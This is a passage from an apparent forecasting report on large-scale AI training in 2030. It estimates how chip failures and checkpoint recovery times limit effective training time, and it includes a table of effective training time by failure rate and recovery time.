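DeepMind's simulations suggest that in such a system, a run with 16 learners loses about the same share of its time as a synchronous run on one-sixteenth as many chips. Two million Rubins would then lose about the same share as a synchronous group of about 128,000. The table applies the formula for effective training time to a group of that size, again with 2.5 seconds to save a checkpoint.

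| Failures per Rubin, compared with an H100 | Effective training time, 1-minute recovery | Effective training time, 10-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 90% | 61% |
| twice as many | 84% | 39% |
| four times as many | 74% | 16% |

Failures therefore limit the size of a synchronous run, but not necessarily the size of a run split into independent groups that recover quickly. A developer that links several sites to get enough power would have reason to divide its chips this way anyway. DeepMind's method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

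Nobody has publicly demonstrated recovery in about a minute at this scale, but developers have more than three years to improve on Meta's test, and a run this expensive would justify the effort. A reasonable central estimate for effective training time in 2030 is 85%, with a range of 75% to 95%. A run at the top of that range would get only 27% more compute than one at the bottom, which is much less than the difference between the low and high estimates of run share.
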